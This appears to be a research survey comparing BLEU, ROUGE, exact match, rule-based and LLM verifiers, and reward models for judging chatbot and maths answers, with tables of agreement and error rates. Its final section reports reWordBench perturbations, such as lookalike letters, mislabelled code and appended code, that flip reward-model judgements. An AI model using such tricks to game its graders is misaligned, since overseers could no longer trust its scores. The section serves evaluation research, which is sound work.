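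This is less of a problem in practice than the example suggests. C is an artificial candidate that differs from the reference in one digit, while two real chatbot replies differ in dozens of ways. A reply with the right facts tends to contain several words that a wrong one lacks, and a reply that follows the instructions tends to have the same parts as the reference.

Chang and colleagues describe a user who asked for the world population in 2000, with one answer in Ukrainian and one in English. Claude's reference answer had a heading for each language and gave the figure 6.1 billion. The response that the user preferred scored 0.18 and the other scored 0.10, partly because the preferred response matched the two language headings and the number 6.1.

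In a second example, the prompt described some financial advice and asked for a reply in JSON, a structured data format, saying whether the advice was fraudulent. The response that followed the format scored 8.7 out of 100 on BLEU, and the other, in plain prose, scored 2.7. The researchers present this as evidence that BLEU picks up both format and factual accuracy, but both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, so the example is evidence only about format. Both examples come from pairs on which BLEU agreed with the user, so they show how the score can work, but the agreement figures are a better guide to how often it does.

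### Better references or more of them

The single-reference tests all used the same formula and pairs, so the gap between 60.9% and over 72% comes entirely from differences in the references. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, wrote references so poor that BLEU did worse than picking the longer response. Gemini is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but its references were less useful, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the candidates.

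The number of references seems to matter less. Agreement rose steadily as Chang and colleagues went from one reference to five, but the best single reference already gave more than 72%, so the other four added about two points at most. The rise is also hard to interpret because the mix of writers changed. The set of two references contained Gemini and DeepSeek, the set of three added o4-mini, and Claude, one of the two best writers on its own, came in only with the fourth. Some of the apparent benefit of more references may therefore come from adding Claude's. For someone with a limited budget, one good reference of about the right length looks like the best choice.

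With a single reference by Claude, ROUGE-L and the semantic metric BERTScore reached about the same agreement as BLEU. BERTScore should have done better than the other two if exact wording were the main obstacle, so the results on these data support the view that earlier failures had more to do with the references than with counting words.

The researchers also averaged BLEU with a reward model. The two use different scales, so they first standardised each score by subtracting its mean over all examples and dividing by its standard deviation. For two responses to the same prompt, the means cancel, and the combined score favours y₁ over y₂ when

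(BLEU₁ − BLEU₂)/s_BLEU + (r₁ − r₂)/s_r > 0

where s_BLEU and s_r are the two standard deviations. A large lead on one score can outweigh a small deficit on the other. With one reference by Claude, the average agreed with users more often than either score did alone. That could only happen if BLEU and the reward model make partly different mistakes, so an evaluator who already runs a reward model can still gain something from a reference.

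The weighting could probably be improved. A reward model's scores are offset by different amounts for different prompts, which increases s_r but doesn't help to rank two responses to the same prompt. The reward model therefore gets less weight than it would if s_r were calculated from score differences within pairs.

Chang and colleagues sorted about 18,000 Chatbot Arena conversations into six groups and scored them against one reference by Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but was weak on maths and reasoning, which made up about a sixth of the conversations. The researchers attribute this weakness to equivalent expressions that look completely different, such as "1/2" and "0.5", which share nothing that BLEU can count. They also suspect that the program that splits text into words contributes, because it handles equations badly, as well as languages that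 don't put spaces between words. An overall figure like 74.2% therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and it would be lower on a test with more maths.

### References written by people

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, ran an independent test with human-written references. They took 438 instructions from 11 kinds of task and paired responses from a pool of 32 models with those of a fixed baseline model, making 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair without seeing the reference. The researchers measured how often a scoring method matched the majority view of three judges, averaged over every choice of three from the four. They did the same calculation for the judge left out, which measures how well people predict each other.

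The table compares ROUGE with two LLM judges that had no reference. All figures are percentages.

| Task | ROUGE | GPT-4 as judge | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 70.3 | 54.8 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| Rewriting | 70.4 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Fact checking | 70.3 | 56.3 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 61.0 | 69.0 | 66.8 | 74.3 |
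| Summaries | 55.0 | 53.3 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Classification | 50.0 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| All 11 tasks | 60.3 | 59.4 | 66.2 | 67.0 |

Random guessing scored 48.2%, so ROUGE was about two thirds of the way from guessing to the score of another person. ROUGE narrowly beat GPT-4, but GPT-4's agreement may have been lower because it could also declare a tie, which people did only 4.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was clearly better than both.

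The differences between tasks are more informative than the average. ROUGE was as good as another person, or nearly so, on questions about a given text, rewriting and fact checking, where the source text or the facts largely determine what a good response contains. It was barely better than guessing on brainstorming, where two good lists of ideas may have nothing in common. Its low score on numerical reasoning fits the weakness Chang and colleagues found in maths. ROUGE also did poorly on classification, which has clear right answers, because the right answer may be a single word such as "childish" or "mature" in a paragraph of explanation, where it barely affects the score.

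ROUGE's 60.3% here is far below BLEU's 74.2% on Chatbot Arena, but the two tests aren't equally hard. Lyu and colleagues balanced the lengths of the responses, so picking the longer response got only 43.1% on their test, compared with 65.1% on Chatbot Arena.

Lyu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write a second set of references. The human-written references worked better for the LLM judges, but ROUGE agreed with people more when the model had written the reference. They attribute this to style, since models write more like each other than like people, and suggest that this similarity biases simple scores. "Bias" is an odd word here, because the change brought ROUGE closer to human judgement. Still, some of BLEU's success on Chatbot Arena may come from a shared style, and could disappear when the candidates come from a model that writes differently.

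### How much of the judgement lies in the reference

BLEU's only information about what makes a response good comes from the reference, so its agreement with people depends mainly on the model that wrote the reference. Replacing Claude's references with those of a very small model lowered that agreement by more than eleven points.

Judging text by its resemblance to a reference can still be sound. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences. With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time on average. Agreement was 73.3% when each judge first wrote its own reference and 74.0% when it was given one by the stronger GPT-4o, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement rose to 79.1% only when the prompt also explained in detail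 how to use the reference.

Another of their prompts told the judge only to pick the response more similar to the reference, and it scored 77.7%. Similarity alone therefore worked almost as well as the full instructions. The gains were largest on a set of trick pairs in which the worse response often looks better on the surface, where the similarity prompt scored 74.1% and the basic prompt 61.7%. This supports the main idea behind overlap scores, though the judges could recognise similar meaning, which BLEU can't do.

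*RAVEL* (2026) also found that a good reference was the most important part of its LLM judge's set-up. Without one, the judge's agreement with people on an end-to-end writing task was only 56%.

The best reason to have Claude write a reference for BLEU, instead of asking it which response is better, is that a reference can be reused. Shi and colleagues generated five responses to each of 60,000 prompts and had an LLM judge compare every pair, which took 600,000 judgements. The references for those prompts cost them about $40, and the faster BLEU program could score all 300,000 responses in about four minutes. The evidence is mixed on whether an overlap score is good enough for training. Chang and colleagues found BLEU competitive with a reward model, but in Shi and colleagues' experiments ROUGE fell well behind one.

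A harder problem is scoring a model when no stronger one exists to write the references. The Chatbot Arena conversations date from 2023 and the best references came from 2025 models, so the models that wrote those references were about two years newer than most of the models being scored. A developer scoring the best model available today can't get references from a stronger one, and the candidates may turn out better than the references, as happened with the 2020 summaries. None of these studies tested references and candidates of equal strength, but the 60.9% agreement when the tiny Qwen model wrote the references gives some idea of how far agreement can fall when references are weak.

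Human experts could write or correct the references instead. When Shi and colleagues gave frontier models human-edited references for the trick pairs, all of the models judged the pairs better. Word-overlap scores may not improve in the same way, because ROUGE did worse with human references than with references written by a model.

*RevisEval* (2024) proposes adapting the reference to the response being evaluated, and reports that n-gram scores can give meaningful results on open-ended instructions when the reference is highly relevant. This handles differences in wording, but a language model has to write a new reference for every response. Writing one involves choosing what to keep and what to correct, so the model does most of the judging before BLEU is computed.

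Reward models have an advantage here because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Preferences between two strong responses can train a reward model even if nobody can write a better one. An overlap score needs that better response as a reference, or at least one close to it in quality.

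## The case for exact match

References are much less of a problem when a question has one short answer. No model can write a better reference for the treaty question than "1783". People who favour exact match argue that correctness is the only thing worth measuring for such questions, and that comparing the candidate with the stored answer measures it directly.

The main appeal of exact match is its strictness. The sentence with the wrong year scored 0.875 on ROUGE-1, but it scores 0 on exact match. Fluency, length, politeness and a confident tone can't earn a wrong answer any credit, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Laboratories that run the same program on the same outputs also get the same result, and anyone who doubts a score can compare the output with the reference answer.

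Exact match rejects many correct answers but rarely accepts a wrong one, so the score is close to a lower bound on accuracy. A model that scores 70% gets at least about 70% of the questions right.

### From output to verdict

Language models rarely reply with a bare answer. On a maths problem they usually write out their working first, so a program has to find the answer before it can check it. The usual procedure has four steps:

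1. The evaluator asks the model to put its final answer in a fixed format. In maths this is usually `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around the answer.
2. A program extracts the text inside the braces.
3. The program cleans up the text, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs.
4. The program compares the result with the reference and returns 1 or 0.

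A model that solves a problem but doesn't put its answer in the required box can get the same zero as one that gets the answer wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding by the developers of the Tülu 3 models that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Some evaluators skip extraction and accept any reply that contains the reference. This rule scores all five treaty candidates correctly, since only the wrong one lacks "1783". But it would also accept a reply such as "either 1783 or 1793".

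### Equivalent numbers and formulas

Comparing characters isn't enough for maths. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference is 1/3. A *rule-based verifier* is a program with hand-written rules for recognising such equivalents. One that Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested runs up to three checks:

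- If the two strings are the same, it accepts the answer.
- If both are numbers, it accepts the answer when they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference. This covers "0.50" and "0.5".
- Otherwise it uses SymPy, a program for algebra, to test whether the two formulas are equal, as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are.

As a side effect, the second check makes the verifier accept 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the two differ by exactly 0.01%. In Xin's test, the verifier rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The three other verifiers in the test rejected all the off-by-one answers.

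Xin also measured how often verifiers reject correct answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A perfect verifier would accept every rewrite, but the four she tested accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2%. The two lowest figures come from different settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, and the two settings gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs. So exact match gives everyone the same result only if they use the same program with the same settings.

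Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of these failures under Math-Verify's default setting, which could reject a correct answer because of a full stop after it. The verifier with three checks accepted every correct rewrite it could parse, but it failed to parse 12.7% of the correct rewrites, including every unreduced fraction like 12/36.

These percentages are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions as Xin did. She also scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle, so the four figures don't cover exactly the same inputs. About two fifths of the reference answers were artificial, and without those the best verifier accepted 88.3%.

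### Missed answers on real maths problems

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested verifiers on answers generated by models. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and collected 8,000 responses in total. GPT-4o labelled whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of its labels, including some for science questions, and almost always agreed with them.

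For a verifier, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. All three rule-based verifiers had a precision of at least 99% on every dataset, which supports the claim that exact match gives a lower bound. Recall was lower, and the table shows it as a percentage for responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length. The last row combines the third rule-based verifier with a language model that also acts as a verifier.

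| Verifier | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 99.6 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 97.6 |

The paper's main figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the simplest of the three rule-based verifiers. The other two average 92% and 93%, but they still reject some correct answers, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. All three did far worse on a set of questions from science and other fields, where recall was between 35% and 58%, so the case for exact match is much stronger in mathematics than in subjects with less standard notation.

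Huang and colleagues also found that a verifier's recall falls as the models being scored get stronger. Weaker models mostly solve easy problems, whose answers tend to be simple numbers. Stronger models also solve harder problems, whose answers can be long formulas with many equivalent forms. Suppose a verifier accepts 99% of correct answers to easy problems and 75% of correct answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. Its recall is 99% for a model that solves 100 easy problems, but 91% for a model that also solves 50 hard ones.

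Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a figure that looks far worse. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems, and a rule-based verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of those were correct, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

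The 38% is the share of rejected responses that were wrongly rejected, though the paper's abstract applies it to all responses. The verifier wrongly rejected about 87,000 of roughly a million responses, or 9%, close to what Huang and colleagues found. The share of rejections that are mistakes also rises as the model improves, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers to reject.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers, and 16.4% turned out to be correct. These had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalence.

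A right answer doesn't prove sound reasoning either. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%. The lower bound applies only to how many answers are correct, not to how the model reached them.

### Language models as verifiers

A *model-based verifier* is a language model that decides whether a candidate answer is equivalent to a reference answer, sometimes with the question as additional input. This task is easier than a reward model's because the verifier has the reference.

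Huang and colleagues got the best results by combining the two kinds of verifier. The rules run first, and the model checks only the answers they reject, so it can accept a correct answer that the rules missed but can't overturn an acceptance. A small general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had a recall of only 72% to 78% alone because it tended to overthink simple cases. Combined with Math-Verify, it reached 90% to 98%.

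The last row of the table uses General-Verifier, a model of the same size trained for this job. It recovered most of the answers the rules had missed, and precision stayed between 98.0% and 99.7%. On ordinary answers, this looks like the best way to keep the strictness of exact match without rejecting correct answers that are written differently. But the same study found that some model-based verifiers can mark empty answers as correct.

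Other results are less favourable. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a language model used as a verifier on MATH-500, 500 problems selected from MATH, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

A false-positive rate of 33.6% is compatible with a precision of 98% because the two figures have different denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so it also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. With the error rates from MATH-500, precision would be 91% for a model that gets 80% of the problems right, and 38% for one that gets 20% right. A verifier can therefore have high precision on a strong model's responses even if it accepts many of the wrong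 ones.

### Can a reward model check correctness?

A reward model is an appealing substitute for exact match because it needs no stored answer. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured how well some reward models distinguish correct from incorrect solutions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They set aside about 1,500 examples and made half of the solutions wrong by changing numbers in them. They then applied a threshold to each reward model's score to get a yes-or-no verdict.

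AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model from Nvidia, accepted 2.0% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. A second model, Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, accepted 21.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones. A third model, tested on programming problems, accepted 53% of the wrong programs.

The 2.0% may be optimistic, since a solution with an altered number is probably easier to spot than a mistake a model makes naturally. The 39.2% depends partly on the threshold, since a lower one would accept more correct solutions but also more wrong ones.

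If the reward model learned from pairs, there may be no good enough threshold, because its scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt. Suppose it scores the right answer to one question 3 and the wrong answer 1, and for another question it scores the right answer 0 and the wrong answer −2. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise agreement is 100%. But any threshold low enough to accept both right answers also accepts the wrong answer that scored 1. Outcome reward models don't learn from pairs, so they shouldn't have this problem, but the Llama model is one of them and it still made many mistakes.

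Checking without a reference also seems to be least reliable on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues had a language model judge solutions without a reference. The judge rejected 0.6% of the correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong solutions the judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models that wrote the solutions got stronger.

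These reward models are small, and larger or newer ones may well do better. On current evidence, though, it makes little sense to use one to check correctness when a reference answer exists. A reward model is more useful for choosing among several answers to the same question, which requires only a ranking. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which tests this kind of ranking.

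### How checking errors change a reported accuracy

Let FP be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for the average score that results:

reported accuracy = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true accuracy

The table applies it to three of the checkers above. All figures are percentages.

| True accuracy | Rule-based checker (FP 0, FN 10.4) | LLM verifier (FP 33.6, FN 16.2) | AceMath-7B-RM (FP 2.0, FN 39.2) |
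|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.9 | 43.6 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 44.8 | 58.7 | 31.4 |
| 80 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 49.0 |

The error rates come from different datasets, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a fair comparison of the methods. The rule-based checker underestimates the accuracy of a model that is truly 80% accurate by about 8 points. The LLM verifier's estimate for that model is closer, but only because its errors partly cancel. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 130 of the 800 correct ones and accepts 67 of the 200 wrong ones. The weakest model gives far more wrong answers for the verifier to accept, and its reported accuracy is more than double its true accuracy.

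If the error rates are the same for every model, these checkers shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. A true difference of 5 points becomes 4.5 with the rule-based checker, 2.9 with AceMath and 2.5 with the LLM verifier. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions. An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy, which turns 71.7% back into 80%.

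Unequal rates can reverse the order. Suppose model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y 75%, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 15% of X's correct answers and 5% of Y's, the reported accuracies are

X: 0.85 × 80% = 68.0%

Y: 0.95 × 75% = 71.3%

The weaker model now leads by more than 3 points. These rates are invented, but stronger models also lost more correct answers in Huang and colleagues' data, where recall averaged 92% for the two strongest. At that rate, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 73.6%. Even if the checker missed none of a weaker model's correct answers, that model would need a true accuracy above 73.6% to overtake the stronger one, so a 10-point lead in true accuracy would be safe.

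In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that string matching and human judges ranked two question-answering systems in opposite orders. On Natural Questions, string matching scored DPR+FiD, which looks up passages and writes a short answer, at 59.2% and ChatGPT-3.5 at 57.9%. Human judges scored the same answers at 68.9% for DPR+FiD and 73.0% for ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers used exact match for DPR+FiD, but for the chat models they required only that the reply contain a reference answer. Even under this looser rule, string matching rejected more of ChatGPT-3.5's correct answers than DPR+FiD's, many because they were worded differently from the reference.

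Wang and colleagues conclude that matching isn't suitable for evaluating such systems, which seems too harsh given their results. Among the five systems they compared, matching put nine of the ten pairs in the same order as people did on Natural Questions (Kendall's tau of 0.8) and all ten on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions (tau of 1.0). On TriviaQA, matching lowered every system's accuracy by between 7 and 8 points, so their order didn't change. On Natural Questions, the loss ranged from about 10 points for DPR+FiD to 17 for GPT-4.

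## Correct answers in different words

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shouldn't change its score, but it can with all three methods. Exact match gives most rewordings zero, word overlap scores fall with every changed word, and a reward model's score can rise or fall.

### What exact match rejects

Bulian and colleagues collected answers that matched none of SQuAD's references and asked raters whether each could replace a reference. The raters, who saw the question and the passage, accepted an answer if it kept all the important information and added nothing misleading, so an answer that improved on the reference also passed. They accepted 55% of the answer-reference pairs. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time, so the result depends little on individual raters' taste.

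One answer can appear in several pairs, so the effect on each system's accuracy is more informative. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the exact match and human scores.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | People | Rejected answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 41 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 71 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 68 |

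For the two strong systems, about seven in ten rejections were mistakes. Luke's lead over XLNet shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.1, which is well within the margin of error.

SQuAD's systems copy their answers from a passage, which limits how differently they can phrase them. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied systems that had no such passage to copy from or had to find one themselves. They put 301 questions from Natural Questions to 12 systems and judged the 1,490 distinct answers by hand. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, and sorted them by the reason for the mismatch:

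| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | the US Postal Service as a government monopoly, missing from the references |
| More or less specific | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "K'iche" given as Mexico's largest ethnic group instead of "Mestizos" |

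The researchers also had a category for equal or nearly equal numbers, but it must be tiny because the other shares add up to about 100%.

Only about half of these mistakes were about wording. "The US Postal Service" doesn't mean the same as any of the references, so even a perfect test of equivalence would reject it. Kamalloo and colleagues tried three more flexible judges on the 493 answers. BEM, a small classifier that Bulian and colleagues had trained on their ratings, still rejected 217. The language model InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137. All three judges accepted most of the paraphrases but did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

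Flexible judges also accept some wrong answers. People rejected 86 of InstructGPT's own answers, 47 of which contained claims that no evidence supported. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

People don't always agree on what counts as the same answer. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) adapted the rules of trivia contests, whose organizers have settled such disputes for decades. Their rules accept "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" but reject "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", although both pairs have a token F1 of 0.5. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted a bare year in place of a full date, so under stricter rules exact match would have been right to reject some of the 15% in their "more or less specific" group. Even the professional judges on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* reversed a decision after ruling "endoscope" wrong when the expected answer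 was "laparoscope".

### When the ranking changes

In Kamalloo and colleagues' test of 12 systems, exact match scored every system too low and also ranked them incorrectly. InstructGPT came last on exact match with 12.6%, but people put its accuracy at 71.4%. With 64 example questions and answers in its prompt, it came second from last on exact match with 33.9%, but first in the human evaluation with 75.8%. Kendall's tau between the exact match ranking and the human one was only 0.23. Token F1 did slightly better at 0.37.

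Most of the disagreement comes from those two versions of InstructGPT. Without them, tau for exact match rises to 0.66. The other ten systems had been trained to give short answers like the references, so exact match underestimated them by more similar amounts. This also helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who accepted any chat reply that contained a reference answer, found a tau of 0.8 on Natural Questions.

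The problem persists with newer models. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, where about half the questions have no answer in the passage and the model should decline to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match, 86.7 to 85.2. Another language model then gave partial or full credit to answers that exact match had rejected if they matched a reference in meaning, which put Claude ahead, 92.8 to 91.7. When the judge considered only whether the passage supported the answer, both models scored 98.0.

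That last figure is probably too high. The judge accepted more than 90% of the answers that the two models gave to questions labelled unanswerable, so either many of the labels are wrong or the judge is lenient. The exact match results also look odd, because Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model, rose from 56.9 to 90.9 after training on the task and beat both frontier models. It probably learned when to decline and how the references are phrased, more than it learned to read better than Claude.

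*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) uses eight ordered classes instead of just right and wrong. An exact, equivalent or alternative correct answer ranks highest, followed by a correct answer with valid extra information, a partial answer, a correct answer with false additions, an invalid answer and a contradictory one. People sorted 999 answers from each of three models into these classes. In the table, the first four classes count as correct.

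| Model | Repeated the reference | Correct in any form | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 111 | 827 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 532 | 251 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 811 | 73 |

Exact match would credit roughly the answers in the first column, so it would rank Gemini above Qwen, although Qwen gave 279 more correct answers. Few verbatim matches were likely because the references came from multiple-choice tests and the prompt asked for short sentences. This setup is unfavorable to exact match, but similar conditions arise when someone turns a multiple-choice test into an open one without writing new references.

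*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge in different cultures, kept exact match because similar answers can still be wrong. For example, if people in a country eat croissants for breakfast, "cake" and "bread" are close in meaning but incorrect. The organisers reduced words to their basic forms in some languages and removed accents in others, which allows for differences in word form or accents without accepting related foods.

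Low scores don't necessarily mean the matching is unfair. *Eye-Q* (2026), a set of picture puzzles with a hidden phrase, measured how close the rejected answers were in meaning to the right one, and most weren't close at all. Reading a sample of the rejected answers is an easy way to find out whether the matching is unfair or the answers are wrong.

### What a synonym costs an overlap score

An overlap score can give a paraphrase partial credit. The table shows how four changes affect the score of a candidate that otherwise matches a reference of ten different words.

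| Change | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the fifth word | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Replace the last word | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Swap the two halves | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Replace every second word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The fifth word belongs to two two-word runs, three three-word runs and four four-word runs, and replacing it breaks all of them. The last word belongs to only one of each. Replacing a given word lowers the score by the same amount whether the new word is a perfect synonym or a serious error, so the treaty sentence lost little for its wrong year, while a correct paraphrase lost most of its score.

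Two synonyms can reduce a short sentence's BLEU score to zero. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "It is freezing today" with the reference "The weather is cold today". Half the candidate's words match, but none of its bigrams do, so its score is zero.

An incomplete answer that uses the reference's own words can therefore score higher than a complete one in different words. Yotkova and colleagues had a language model write answers of each class, including equivalent and partial ones, then checked how often each metric scored the better answer higher. ROUGE-L scored an equivalent answer above a partial one in 23% of pairs, and BLEU did so in 36%. The test counts ties as failures, which lowers these figures, but ties are unlikely to explain most of the result because partial answers usually share some words with the reference.

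They propose a score of their own, CAP, which turns the question and each answer into a statement. A language model then estimates how likely it is that one statement follows from the other (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral):

D(a → b) = P(entailment) + 0.3 × P(neutral)

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference)

CAP put the better answer first in 77.7% of all pairs, against 55.4% for ROUGE-L and 51.6% for BLEU. Its serious flaw is that it can score a partial answer above a fully correct one. If a question asks for three European cities and the reference is "Paris, Rome and Berlin", the answer "Paris and Rome" follows from the reference, but the reference doesn't follow from it. If the language model gives both judgments full confidence, CAP is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.90. An answer that names all three cities and correctly adds their countries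 follows from the reference only with outside knowledge. If the model classifies that direction as neutral, CAP is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15, or 0.41. "Madrid, Oslo and Vienna" is as correct as the reference but gets 0.30, because it is neutral in both directions. In the experiment, CAP put a correct answer with valid extra information above a partial one in only 16% of pairs, worse than either ROUGE-L or BLEU.

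### What extra references can repair

Bulian and colleagues computed token F1 with one reference answer per question and with all available references, three on average. The extra references raised all three systems' scores by about 7.5 points and reduced Luke's gap to the human score from 9.5 points to 1.8.

How much multiple reference answers help depends on how they differ. In one SQuAD question that Sekharan and colleagues discuss, all three references are the same phrase about a round trip through all sites in Milan, cut off at different points. A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but gets zero on exact match.

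Listing every correct wording quickly becomes impractical. If an answer has three places where a writer could choose among four expressions, there are 64 possible versions (4 × 4 × 4), and exact match needs a reference for each one. Kamalloo and colleagues tested an alternative on an older set of questions whose references are patterns that can each match many spellings and word orders. Apart from the two versions of InstructGPT, pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but it underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

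In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a gap between models comes from phrasing. They trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had seen the same facts. They gave the Spanish models translated questions and scored the answers by exact match against translated references. The smallest English model, with 1 billion parameters, led its Spanish counterpart by 2.2 points on Natural Questions and 6.1 on TriviaQA. Adding paraphrased references and improving the prompts reduced these leads to 0.03 and 4.4 points.

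The paper's claim that extra phrasings eliminated the gap on Natural Questions is too strong, because the new prompts also included five worked examples in the model's own language, and their effect can't be separated from that of the references. Among the largest models, the Spanish one led by 0.6 points on Natural Questions before the correction and by 0.8 after it. On TriviaQA, averaging the verdicts of three LLM judges brought every gap below 2 points, which suggests that the longer list of references still missed many correct answers.

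Adding references can't fix an ambiguous question or undo the harm done by a wrong reference, which someone has to remove. When a metric keeps the best score over all references, as exact match and token F1 do, adding a reference can never lower a candidate's score, but it can raise the score of a wrong answer that resembles the new reference. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" gets a token F1 of more than 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP".

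### Paraphrases and reward models

Exact match and overlap scores predictably mark down correct paraphrases, and adding a reference with the new wording can restore the lost points. A reward model has no reference to match, so a paraphrase doesn't automatically lose points. But small changes in wording can alter the score in ways that nobody can predict without running the model.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by altering the prompts or responses of RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should leave the better response better. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitated ordinary variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and a third group targeted code, maths or safety questions. They tested seven reward models and three LLM judges that led the public rankings in December 2024. The table shows the percentage of pairs that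 three of the reward models and one judge ranked correctly before and after some of the changes.

| Change | Skywork (8 billion) | InternLM2 (20 billion) | Skywork (27 billion) | Skywork-Critic judge (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| Add typing errors | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
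| Swap in lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Swap the answer formats in maths | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Label good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| Append the other response's code | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

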